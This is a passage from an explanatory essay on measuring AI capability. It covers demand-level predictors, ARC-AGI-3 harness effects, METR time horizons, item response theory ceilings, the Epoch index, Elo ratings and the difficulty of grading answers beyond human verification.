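Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions by training a random forest for each AI model, rather than by subtracting demands from abilities as in the example. A random forest is a standard statistical method that averages the results of many decision trees. Each forest takes an item's 18 demand levels and guessing score and estimates the probability that the AI model will answer correctly. Its accuracy is therefore direct evidence that the demand levels are informative, but only indirect evidence for the ability profiles.

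They compared the random forest that uses demand levels with two predictors that use the text of the question. One was another random forest, which received an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to predict success from the full text. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each AI model whose success it predicted, while the random forest with demand levels took about four seconds on a laptop chip.

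A good predictor separates the items a model will get right from those it will get wrong. AUC again measures this, as the chance that a success gets a higher prediction than a failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The predicted probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model succeeds. If a predictor gives about 80% to each of 1,000 items and the model gets 780 right, the gap is 2 percentage points, or 0.02. The calibration error is the average of such gaps over ten bands of probability, weighted by the number of items in each.

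| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08*) | 0.69* (0.12*) |
| Average of word codes | 0.81* (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05*) | 0.48* (0.11*) |

Each cell gives the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets. The figures are averages over 15 AI models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. Figures with an asterisk come from the preprint, because the main text in *Nature* describes these results only in words or omits them.

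On familiar tasks, the trained language model separated successes from failures as well as the demand levels did. It did worse on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned features of the text that helped only on the old ones. The predictor that used word codes fell to about the level of guessing. Its AUC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so it tended to give higher probabilities of success to the questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

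An AUC of 0.75 means that a success gets a lower prediction than a failure about a quarter of the time. The demand levels also had a much smaller advantage in AUC for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1. In the preprint, the AUC for o1 on new benchmarks was 0.710 with the demand levels and 0.704 with the trained language model. The demand levels were still much better calibrated for o1, with a calibration error of 0.015 compared with 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items. Without such items, a strong model seldom fails, so a predictor has few failures to learn from.

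GPT-4o rated the items, helped to grade the answers, and was also one of the 15 models. It was the most predictable of them, with an AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. The two rival predictors, which didn't use GPT-4o's ratings, also predicted it best, and ratings by DeepSeek-V3 worked about as well. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was predictable because it gave higher ratings to questions that were hard for it. Another possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues had removed about 12% of the items because two graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answers were correct.

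Good predictions don't show that each scale measures the capacity in its name. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor did fairly well with only atypicality, volume and the guessing score, none of which is a cognitive capacity. They take this as a sign that existing benchmarks are full of irrelevant sources of difficulty. It also means that part of ADeLe's success comes from measuring how common, short or easy to guess the questions are. With only six of the 19 measures, the average AUC was within about 0.01 to 0.03 of the full set's.

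### What counted as new

For the "new tasks" column, Zhou and colleagues trained the predictor without any items from certain tasks, then tested it on those tasks. It could still learn from other tasks in the same benchmark. For the "new benchmarks" column, they left out whole benchmarks. In both cases, the items were new to the predictor, but the AI model might have seen them in its training data.

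The results therefore show that one can often predict a model's success on a type of question from its results on other types, but not that the model can cope with unfamiliar problems. In principle, the performance of a model that had memorised every common question and failed every unusual one would be easy to predict, because atypicality is one of the scales.

Even the new benchmarks resembled the old ones. All the items were in English text, and each had an answer that a grading model could check. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that required writing long passages or had several valid answers. This evidence supports predictions about another exam question much better than predictions about whether a system could run a laboratory for a month.

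The 15 models were six from OpenAI (from Babbage-002 to o1), five versions of Meta's Llama 3, and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Their accuracy on the battery ranged from 10% to 84%. None is more recent than January 2025, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for the leading systems of late 2026. A current system would probably answer most of the items correctly, so a predictor could be right nearly always by predicting success every time. Zhou and colleagues say that the battery needs harder items and that the scales should cover more abilities.

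### Skill and the ability to acquire it

ADeLe estimates what a model can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such skill isn't the same as intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new situations differed from that experience.

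Suppose a woman has played ten games of a new board game and a computer program has played ten million, and they are now equally skilled, each winning half their games against the same opponent. The program's developer could raise its skill, and its score on a test of that skill, by training it on another ten million games or by writing good strategies into its code. Neither change would have to make the program any better at learning a different game.

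Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series of tests to measure the ability to learn from little experience. In the first two versions, the subject sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help much. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, publishes the cost per task because it holds that an intelligent system should solve problems with few resources. It received 15,154 entries for its 2025 competition, and the best solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, at $0.20 per task.

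ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the ability measured by the first two versions as "passive", because the puzzle provides all the evidence the subject will get. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try actions to see what they do, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player navigates a maze while avoiding guards and moving patrols.

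According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve all the games, though not necessarily every person can solve every game. The test takes the number of actions into account because a model that finishes a level after thousands of random moves has shown less ability to learn than one that finishes in twenty.

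### The same model with two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model, including its tools, memory and instructions).

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes between moves, but it must decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the game record when the record gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

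| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the developer's harness and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

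The Standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game when all it can carry forward is its own notes. This makes it suitable for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well the model plays with the memory system its developer built. Since Astra could solve almost everything with that system, its failures with the Standard harness probably had more to do with keeping track of what it had learned than with working out the games.

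For a comparison with people, the developer's harness seems fairer to me than making a player forget everything except her notes after each move.

People remember what they were thinking two moves ago without writing it down. But a score with the developer's harness measures the model and its memory system together, so it can't be compared with another model's score with the Standard harness.

Several news outlets made that comparison, contrasting Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the mistake and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had also done better with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled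 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long records allowed it to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, later claimed that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with the official 30.16%. Self-reported results like this need checking on games that developers can't see, because one entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that scores on the public games were an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

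### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up or failed, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

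Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For the maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The people in the baseline had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

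ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It reserves that term for a system that could learn anything people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 samples a small part of that range. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone learning to manage a restaurant has to cope with unreliable suppliers and changing tastes, and may not find out for months whether a decision was a good one. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

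The score also falls short of Chollet's definition because counting actions measures how much experience a model needs within a game, but not how much it had beforehand. Astra's developers may have trained it on many other games, whereas a member of the public might seldom play any. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months could reflect a better general ability to learn, more training on similar games, or both. Unfamiliar games rule out memorised solutions, but not extensive practice at the type of task. Testing the same models on a new format, with no time for developers to prepare, would provide better evidence.

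### Speed of adaptation without a checklist

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose replacing the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

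Goldfeder and colleagues argue first that people aren't general. We seem general because we judge by the tasks we evolved to do and don't notice the others. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

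Their second argument is that specialists outperform generalists. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that a system for predicting protein shapes shouldn't also have to fold laundry. The theorem is good evidence against a system that is best at everything, but much weaker evidence against one that matches people across human tasks, because those tasks have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

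Their objection to batteries is separate from both arguments. They say the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one by one would never end, and a list of human skills would leave out useful abilities that people lack. They also think it's a mistake to measure progress mainly against human performance. They disagree with Chollet on this last point, though his definition is otherwise the closest to theirs.

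But measuring learning speed also requires tasks, because a system always learns something in particular. For example, a tester could take two systems with no relevant knowledge and record how many hours each takes to reach a fixed standard.

| | Card game | Reading medical scans | Average, equal weights | Average, card game counts for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 hours | 50 hours | 26 hours | 14 hours |
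| System B | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |

System B adapts faster if the tasks have equal weight, but System A does if the card game counts for more. The tester has to choose the tasks and weights, as the designer of a battery does. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the range to tasks with "utility", but they say they haven't yet defined utility precisely and leave the choice to others. The word "superhuman" in their definition also requires some comparison with people, at least on tasks people can do.

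The tester also has to decide what to count. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, but a ranking by cost or computing time might be different. The required level of skill also matters, because one system may become competent first while another becomes expert first. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account because a system that already knew a task would otherwise appear to adapt to it instantly.

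The proposal can still be useful, because a tester could measure learning speed on a random sample of tasks instead of trying every skill. Using new tasks in each round would also make it harder for developers to train for the test. But no register of important tasks exists to sample from, as a register of voters does for pollsters. Until someone specifies what the sample is meant to represent, the measured learning speed applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

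## Scales that reach above the human range

A spelling test for ten-year-olds can't show which of two novelists is the better speller, because both will get every word right. A battery has the same problem with an AI system that outperforms everyone in the human baseline. The result shows that the system is above the range of the test, but not how far above. To measure such a system, testers need harder questions and need to know how much harder they are than the old ones.

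### How a test loses precision

Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest as a way to combine scores, places subjects and questions on a single scale. In one common version, the chance that a subject answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ (theta) is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. ADeLe's curve has the same shape, but its demand levels come from a rubric, whereas testers estimate b from subjects' answers.

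An item tells the tester most when its difficulty equals the subject's ability, because success and failure are then equally likely. If the subject was almost certain to succeed, a success adds very little. Statisticians measure this with the test's information, which is the sum over its items

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P),

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√I(θ).

A hypothetical test has 40 items, each with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 2, on a scale where adults have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

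| Ability θ | Chance of success per item | Expected score out of 40 | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20.0 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 39.6 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 40.0 | 0.01 | 9.5 |

If human abilities follow a normal curve, the most able of 8.2 billion people has an ability of about 6.3. A system with an ability of 8 is therefore better than everyone, but the standard error of 9.5 is larger than the distance between that system and the average adult. (The formula is only approximate this far from b. What matters is that the test provides almost no information there.)

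A subject with an ability of 5 gets full marks 64% of the time, and one with an ability of 8 almost always does. Full marks give no finite best estimate of ability, because a higher ability always fits them slightly better, so the tester can only set a lower limit. A subject with an ability of 3.7 would get full marks about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees full marks can say with 95% confidence that the subject's ability is at least 3.7.

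Adding 40 items with a difficulty of 8 would reduce the standard error at that level to 0.2. But the tester would first have to establish that the items are that difficult. Only about two adults in 100,000 would get such an item right, so a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain nobody who did.

### Two tests that ran out of room

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model solved about 5% of the 50 Tier 4 problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

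The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key lowers the highest score a model can get, since a correct solution earns no mark. But these errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems. Tier 4 did little to separate the models in 2025, when they solved too few of its problems, and it does little now because they fail too few.

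METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, hit a ceiling on a scale with more intuitive units, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it uses this unit because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

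Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is a form of item response theory. METR fits the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the time a task takes people, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Difficulty is therefore the logarithm of human time, and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4 and β is 0.5 (invented figures, with t in minutes), the horizon is 256 minutes, and the model has a 73% chance of completing a 64-minute task.

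In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. The figure is a lower limit, like "at least 3.7" in the invented test.

The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four attempts per task and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how such uncertainties affect the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the timed engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers, by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by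 a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours would become about 7 or 37 hours. Comparing AI with people depends on the level of the horizons, which is much less well established than their growth rate.

*Think Fast*, another set of tasks, measures how well models do when they can't write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a wide range for the model's 50% time horizon, from 8 minutes to an hour.

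METR has since extended its suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This raises the suite's ceiling, but few skilled people will spend weeks on a test task, so the top of the scale has to depend more on estimates of how long people would take than on measured times.

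### Linking tests through shared subjects

If some subjects have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores can put the two tests on one scale. Suppose that Model 1 scores 50% on an easy test and Model 2 scores 88%. If both tests have a slope of 1, Model 2 is two units more able than Model 1. Model 2 then scores 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is two units above Model 2's ability. Model 3 scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty. Model 3 is therefore four units above Model 1, though Models 1 and 3 have never taken the same test.

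The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to many benchmarks and models at once. Its equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The index treats each benchmark as if it were one large item and finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Only differences in capability affect the predictions, so Epoch has to choose a zero and a unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On that scale GPT-4 is at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

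The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its scores. The strong correlations among language models' scores partly support this, but a model trained specially for coding will score higher on coding benchmarks than its number predicts. The method also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. If several developers train on questions like those in one benchmark, the index may underestimate the benchmark's difficulty or overestimate the models' capability.

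The links are weakest near the ceiling. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% is a rise of 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% is a rise of 0.7. Errors in the answer key therefore have a large effect on high scorers' estimates. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that would have scored 99% scores 94%, and its estimated lead over the benchmark's difficulty falls from 4.6 units to 2.8.

Nguyen and Fithian see a trade-off between this index and METR's. Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need to know how long each question takes a person, but its units are harder to interpret. An index of 167 can't be compared with human ability until people take some of the same tests, and even then the comparison requires measurement invariance.

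### Counting how many people succeed

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define difficulty directly in terms of people. If a proportion p of the world's population would answer an item correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p).

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can answer has a level of 1, and an item that one in a thousand can answer has a level of 3.

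Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues start from five sources with known human results. They include PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of people who joined at ages 40 to 69. The researchers give a language model the question, the success rate in the sample and a description of the people in it, and ask it to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, taking into account age, education, health and forgetting. In one PISA question, 19% of students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. If the model's estimate for the world is 10%, the question gets a level of 1.

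To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate for part of a sample, such as its younger members, and asked them to estimate the rate for the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points from using the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' estimates had average errors of 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the unadjusted rates. They also correlated less well with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83). The models did reasonably well for countries such as the United States and England, but for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the correlation was close to zero.

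Even a small error is serious at the top of the scale. If the true proportion is 0.1% and the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the level falls from 3 to about 1.5. The checks used questions that many ordinary people can answer, so they provide little evidence of accuracy on questions that almost nobody can answer.

The scale also has an upper limit of about 9.9, or log₁₀(8,200,000,000), which is the level of a question that only one of 8.2 billion people can answer. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and its level has no finite value. Including the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise the limit only to about 11. A level of 15 would describe a question that one person in a million billion could answer, but far fewer people than that have ever lived.

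Romero and colleagues used their estimates to check ADeLe's assumption that each demand level is about ten times rarer than the one below. The table shows the best-fitting base for five of ADeLe's scales and what it implies.

| Scale | Fitted base B | Drop in the share who succeed over five levels | Level at one person in 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33 million times | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.5 million times | 8.0 |
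| Metacognition | 6.7 | 13,500 times | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3,400 times | 14.0 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 10 times | 49 |

An AI system at level 5 for both comprehension and attention may therefore be much further ahead of people in one than in the other. The last column extrapolates each fitted base far beyond the data. The level of 49 for comprehension mostly reflects how little harder ADeLe's questions get for people as their rated demand rises. For social cognition, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were so few hard questions.

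### Ratings from direct contests

A contest needs no question writer, because each player sets the difficulty for the other. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the item response curve again, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. After a game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. With K = 20, a player who wins a game with an expected score of 0.75 gains 5 points.

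Suppose the best human chess player is rated 2,800 and two engines are rated 3,200 and 3,600. The rating system predicts that the weaker engine would average 0.91 points per game against the person, and that the stronger engine would average the same against the weaker one. It also predicts that the stronger engine would average 0.99 against the person, even if they have never played each other. Magnus Carlsen's highest official rating was 2,882, and computer rating lists put leading chess engines above 3,500. Those lists rely mostly on games between engines, so the exact gap between engines and people is uncertain, but the engines are clearly better.

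Contests can have a ceiling too. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither can improve its score against the other. A single rating also assumes that strength is roughly transitive. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts even games between them.

In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than professionals in ordinary play. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo. KataGo's rating was a good guide to its results against normal opponents, but not against one who knew about this weakness.

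Most cognitive work has no rules that determine a winner. Websites can ask visitors to vote for the better of two AI answers and calculate similar ratings from the votes. These ratings measure what voters prefer, and they extend above the human range only as long as voters can recognise the better answer.

### How much better counts as superhuman

Definitions of very high ability compare a system with the top 1% of skilled adults, the best individual or a large group of experts. These standards place very different demands on a test. Using the 40-item test and the normal curve from before:

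| Standard | Ability needed | Expected score out of 40 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 99% of people | 2.3 | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Better than all but one in 500 | 2.9 | 31.5 | 0.3 |
| Better than all but one in a million | 4.8 | 39.4 | 0.8 |
| Level of the best of 8.2 billion | 6.3 | 39.9 | 2.7 |

The test can settle the first two claims but not the fourth. Percentiles are easier to check than records, but they depend heavily on who is in the population. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which could make "human level" a lower standard than that of healthy, educated adults.

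Whether an AI is "better than the best person" also depends on how thoroughly anyone has searched for that person. Millions of people have competed at chess, so the strongest players are known. If 500 volunteers have tried a new puzzle, the top score is only the best in a small sample.

A team can be considerably better than its best member. Suppose three experts can each solve half of a set of problems, their successes are independent, and they recognise a correct solution when they see one. Together they solve 87.5%, which on the scale above puts the team 1.3 units higher than any of them. Experts often fail on the same problems, so the real gain would usually be smaller. The definition therefore includes the rules for the team, such as its size, tools and deadline.

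Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a more exact rule for comparison with teams. The name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki sorts tasks into families and scores the quality of work on each task from 0 to 1. For each family, the margin is

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s/√n),

where q_A and q_H are the average quality of the AI agent's work and the expert team's, s is the standard deviation of the differences between them from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The agent must have a margin above a cut-off, for example 2, in every family.

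The margin is measured in standard errors, so it shows how confident a tester can be that the agent leads, but not by how much. Suppose an agent averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80, with s = 0.1. On 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 and the agent fails. On 400 tasks it is 2, and the agent passes with the same lead of 0.01. A tester who wanted "superhuman" to mean a substantial advantage would also need to set a minimum lead. Chojecki's quality scores also stop at 1, so an agent can't lead by more than 0.02 if the experts average 0.98.

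Chojecki adds conditions for superintelligence, including low cost and self-improvement that doesn't slow down in most families. A system that beat every expert team at everything could therefore miss the top level because it was too expensive. This may be reasonable in a scale of economic autonomy, but a scale of cognitive ability should report cost separately.

### Whether the capacity stays the same

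A person can multiply 7 by 8 from memory and 47 by 86 with some effort. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers in one's head uses the same rules, but nearly everyone fails because they lose track of the digits. A scale of multiplication items in order of difficulty would start by measuring arithmetic and end by measuring memory, and a reader could not detect the change from the numbers on the scale.

Time horizons could change in a similar way. A task might take a person 40 hours because it needs a difficult insight, or because it has 4,000 easy steps. A system that never tires could complete the easy steps long before it could produce the insight. In METR's November update, models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

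OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A line through these two points implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 25% for writing certain infrastructure code to 79% for monitoring training runs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, because their designers choose tasks that a machine can mark.

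The two-hour figure and METR's 16 hours come from different agents and tasks, and OpenAI's success rates are estimates, so the difference doesn't directly measure the benchmark's error. It does show that "hours of human work" isn't enough to specify difficulty, because an agent's chance of completing a four-hour task depends on the kind of task.

The size of a unit can vary even within the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could also level off or rise sharply beyond the longest tasks, and testers would have no data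 to detect it.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale at all, meaning one on which an extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. The mathematics of item response theory supports part of this argument. Replace each ability θ with A = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with D = exp(b). The curve becomes

P = 1 / (1 + (D/A)^a),

which gives exactly the same chance of success for every subject and item. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress that was steady on the first scale accelerates on the second, and no test result can show which scale is right.

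The choice of scale affects claims about the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The interval covers uncertainty in the scores but not in the choice of scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

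Converting abilities from one scale to another does not change their order. If a system has an ability of 8 and the best person has 6.3, the system is still ahead on the new scale. So a tester can reasonably claim that a system is better than the best person at a stated kind of task, but whether it is twice as far ahead as last year's system was depends on the scale.

Testers can check whether a scale still measures one thing by estimating a system's ability from moderately hard items, predicting its success on much harder ones, and comparing the predictions with the results. The harder items should be of several kinds. If a system with an estimated overall ability of 6 performs at level 8 in algebra and level 4 in geometry, the overall estimate doesn't accurately describe its ability in either subject.

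## Grading answers that people cannot check

Adding harder items to a battery helps only if the tester can tell which answers are right. For an ordinary item, the designer works out the answer in advance. If nobody can solve an item, the tester needs some other way to recognise a correct answer.

Some answers are easy to grade because checking them takes far less work than finding them. In 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors. A tester can write such problems without being able to factor large numbers, by choosing two large primes and revealing only their product.

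For other tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Suppose a system recommends a pension law and claims that it will leave a country better off in a hundred years. To judge the claim now, a grader has to weigh the same evidence about birth rates, technology and politics as the system did. Even waiting a century wouldn't settle the question, because people would see what happened under the law but not what would have happened without it, and they might still disagree about what "better off" means.

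Some questions are easy to grade only when the answer is yes. If a system is asked whether a certain kind of network exists and produces one, a program can confirm that it has the right properties. If no such network exists, the system has no example to submit. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that one existing collection of open problems relies on checks like this, and that its creators estimate 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form.

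### Games and formal proofs

The rules of a game determine who has won, so a weak player can referee a match between two superhuman ones, which is why Elo ratings can extend far above the human range. But the result is a single score for the whole game. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can't reliably tell which of a chess engine's individual moves were mistakes. An engine might blunder and still win if its opponent doesn't take advantage. Testers could also score a system on the profits of a simulated business, but a high score might come from quirks of the simulation.

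A computer can check a proof step by step. In the programming language Lean, a user states a theorem and writes out a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't require an explanation of how anyone found the proof or why it works, so the kernel can grade a proof that no mathematician has read.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI announced ten computer-checked results in August, a mathematician still has to compare each statement with the original problem and judge whether the result matters. One Erdős problem concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved one version and proved another, while a third is still open.

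Writing a proof in Lean can also take much more work than writing it for a mathematician. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A system could therefore find a correct argument but fail the test. Formal proof also doesn't help with questions such as whether a contract is fair, because there are no agreed axioms to derive the answer from.

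### Problems that nobody has solved

The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 had known answers, but a tester can also use unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised their solutions, and a correct answer adds to human knowledge.

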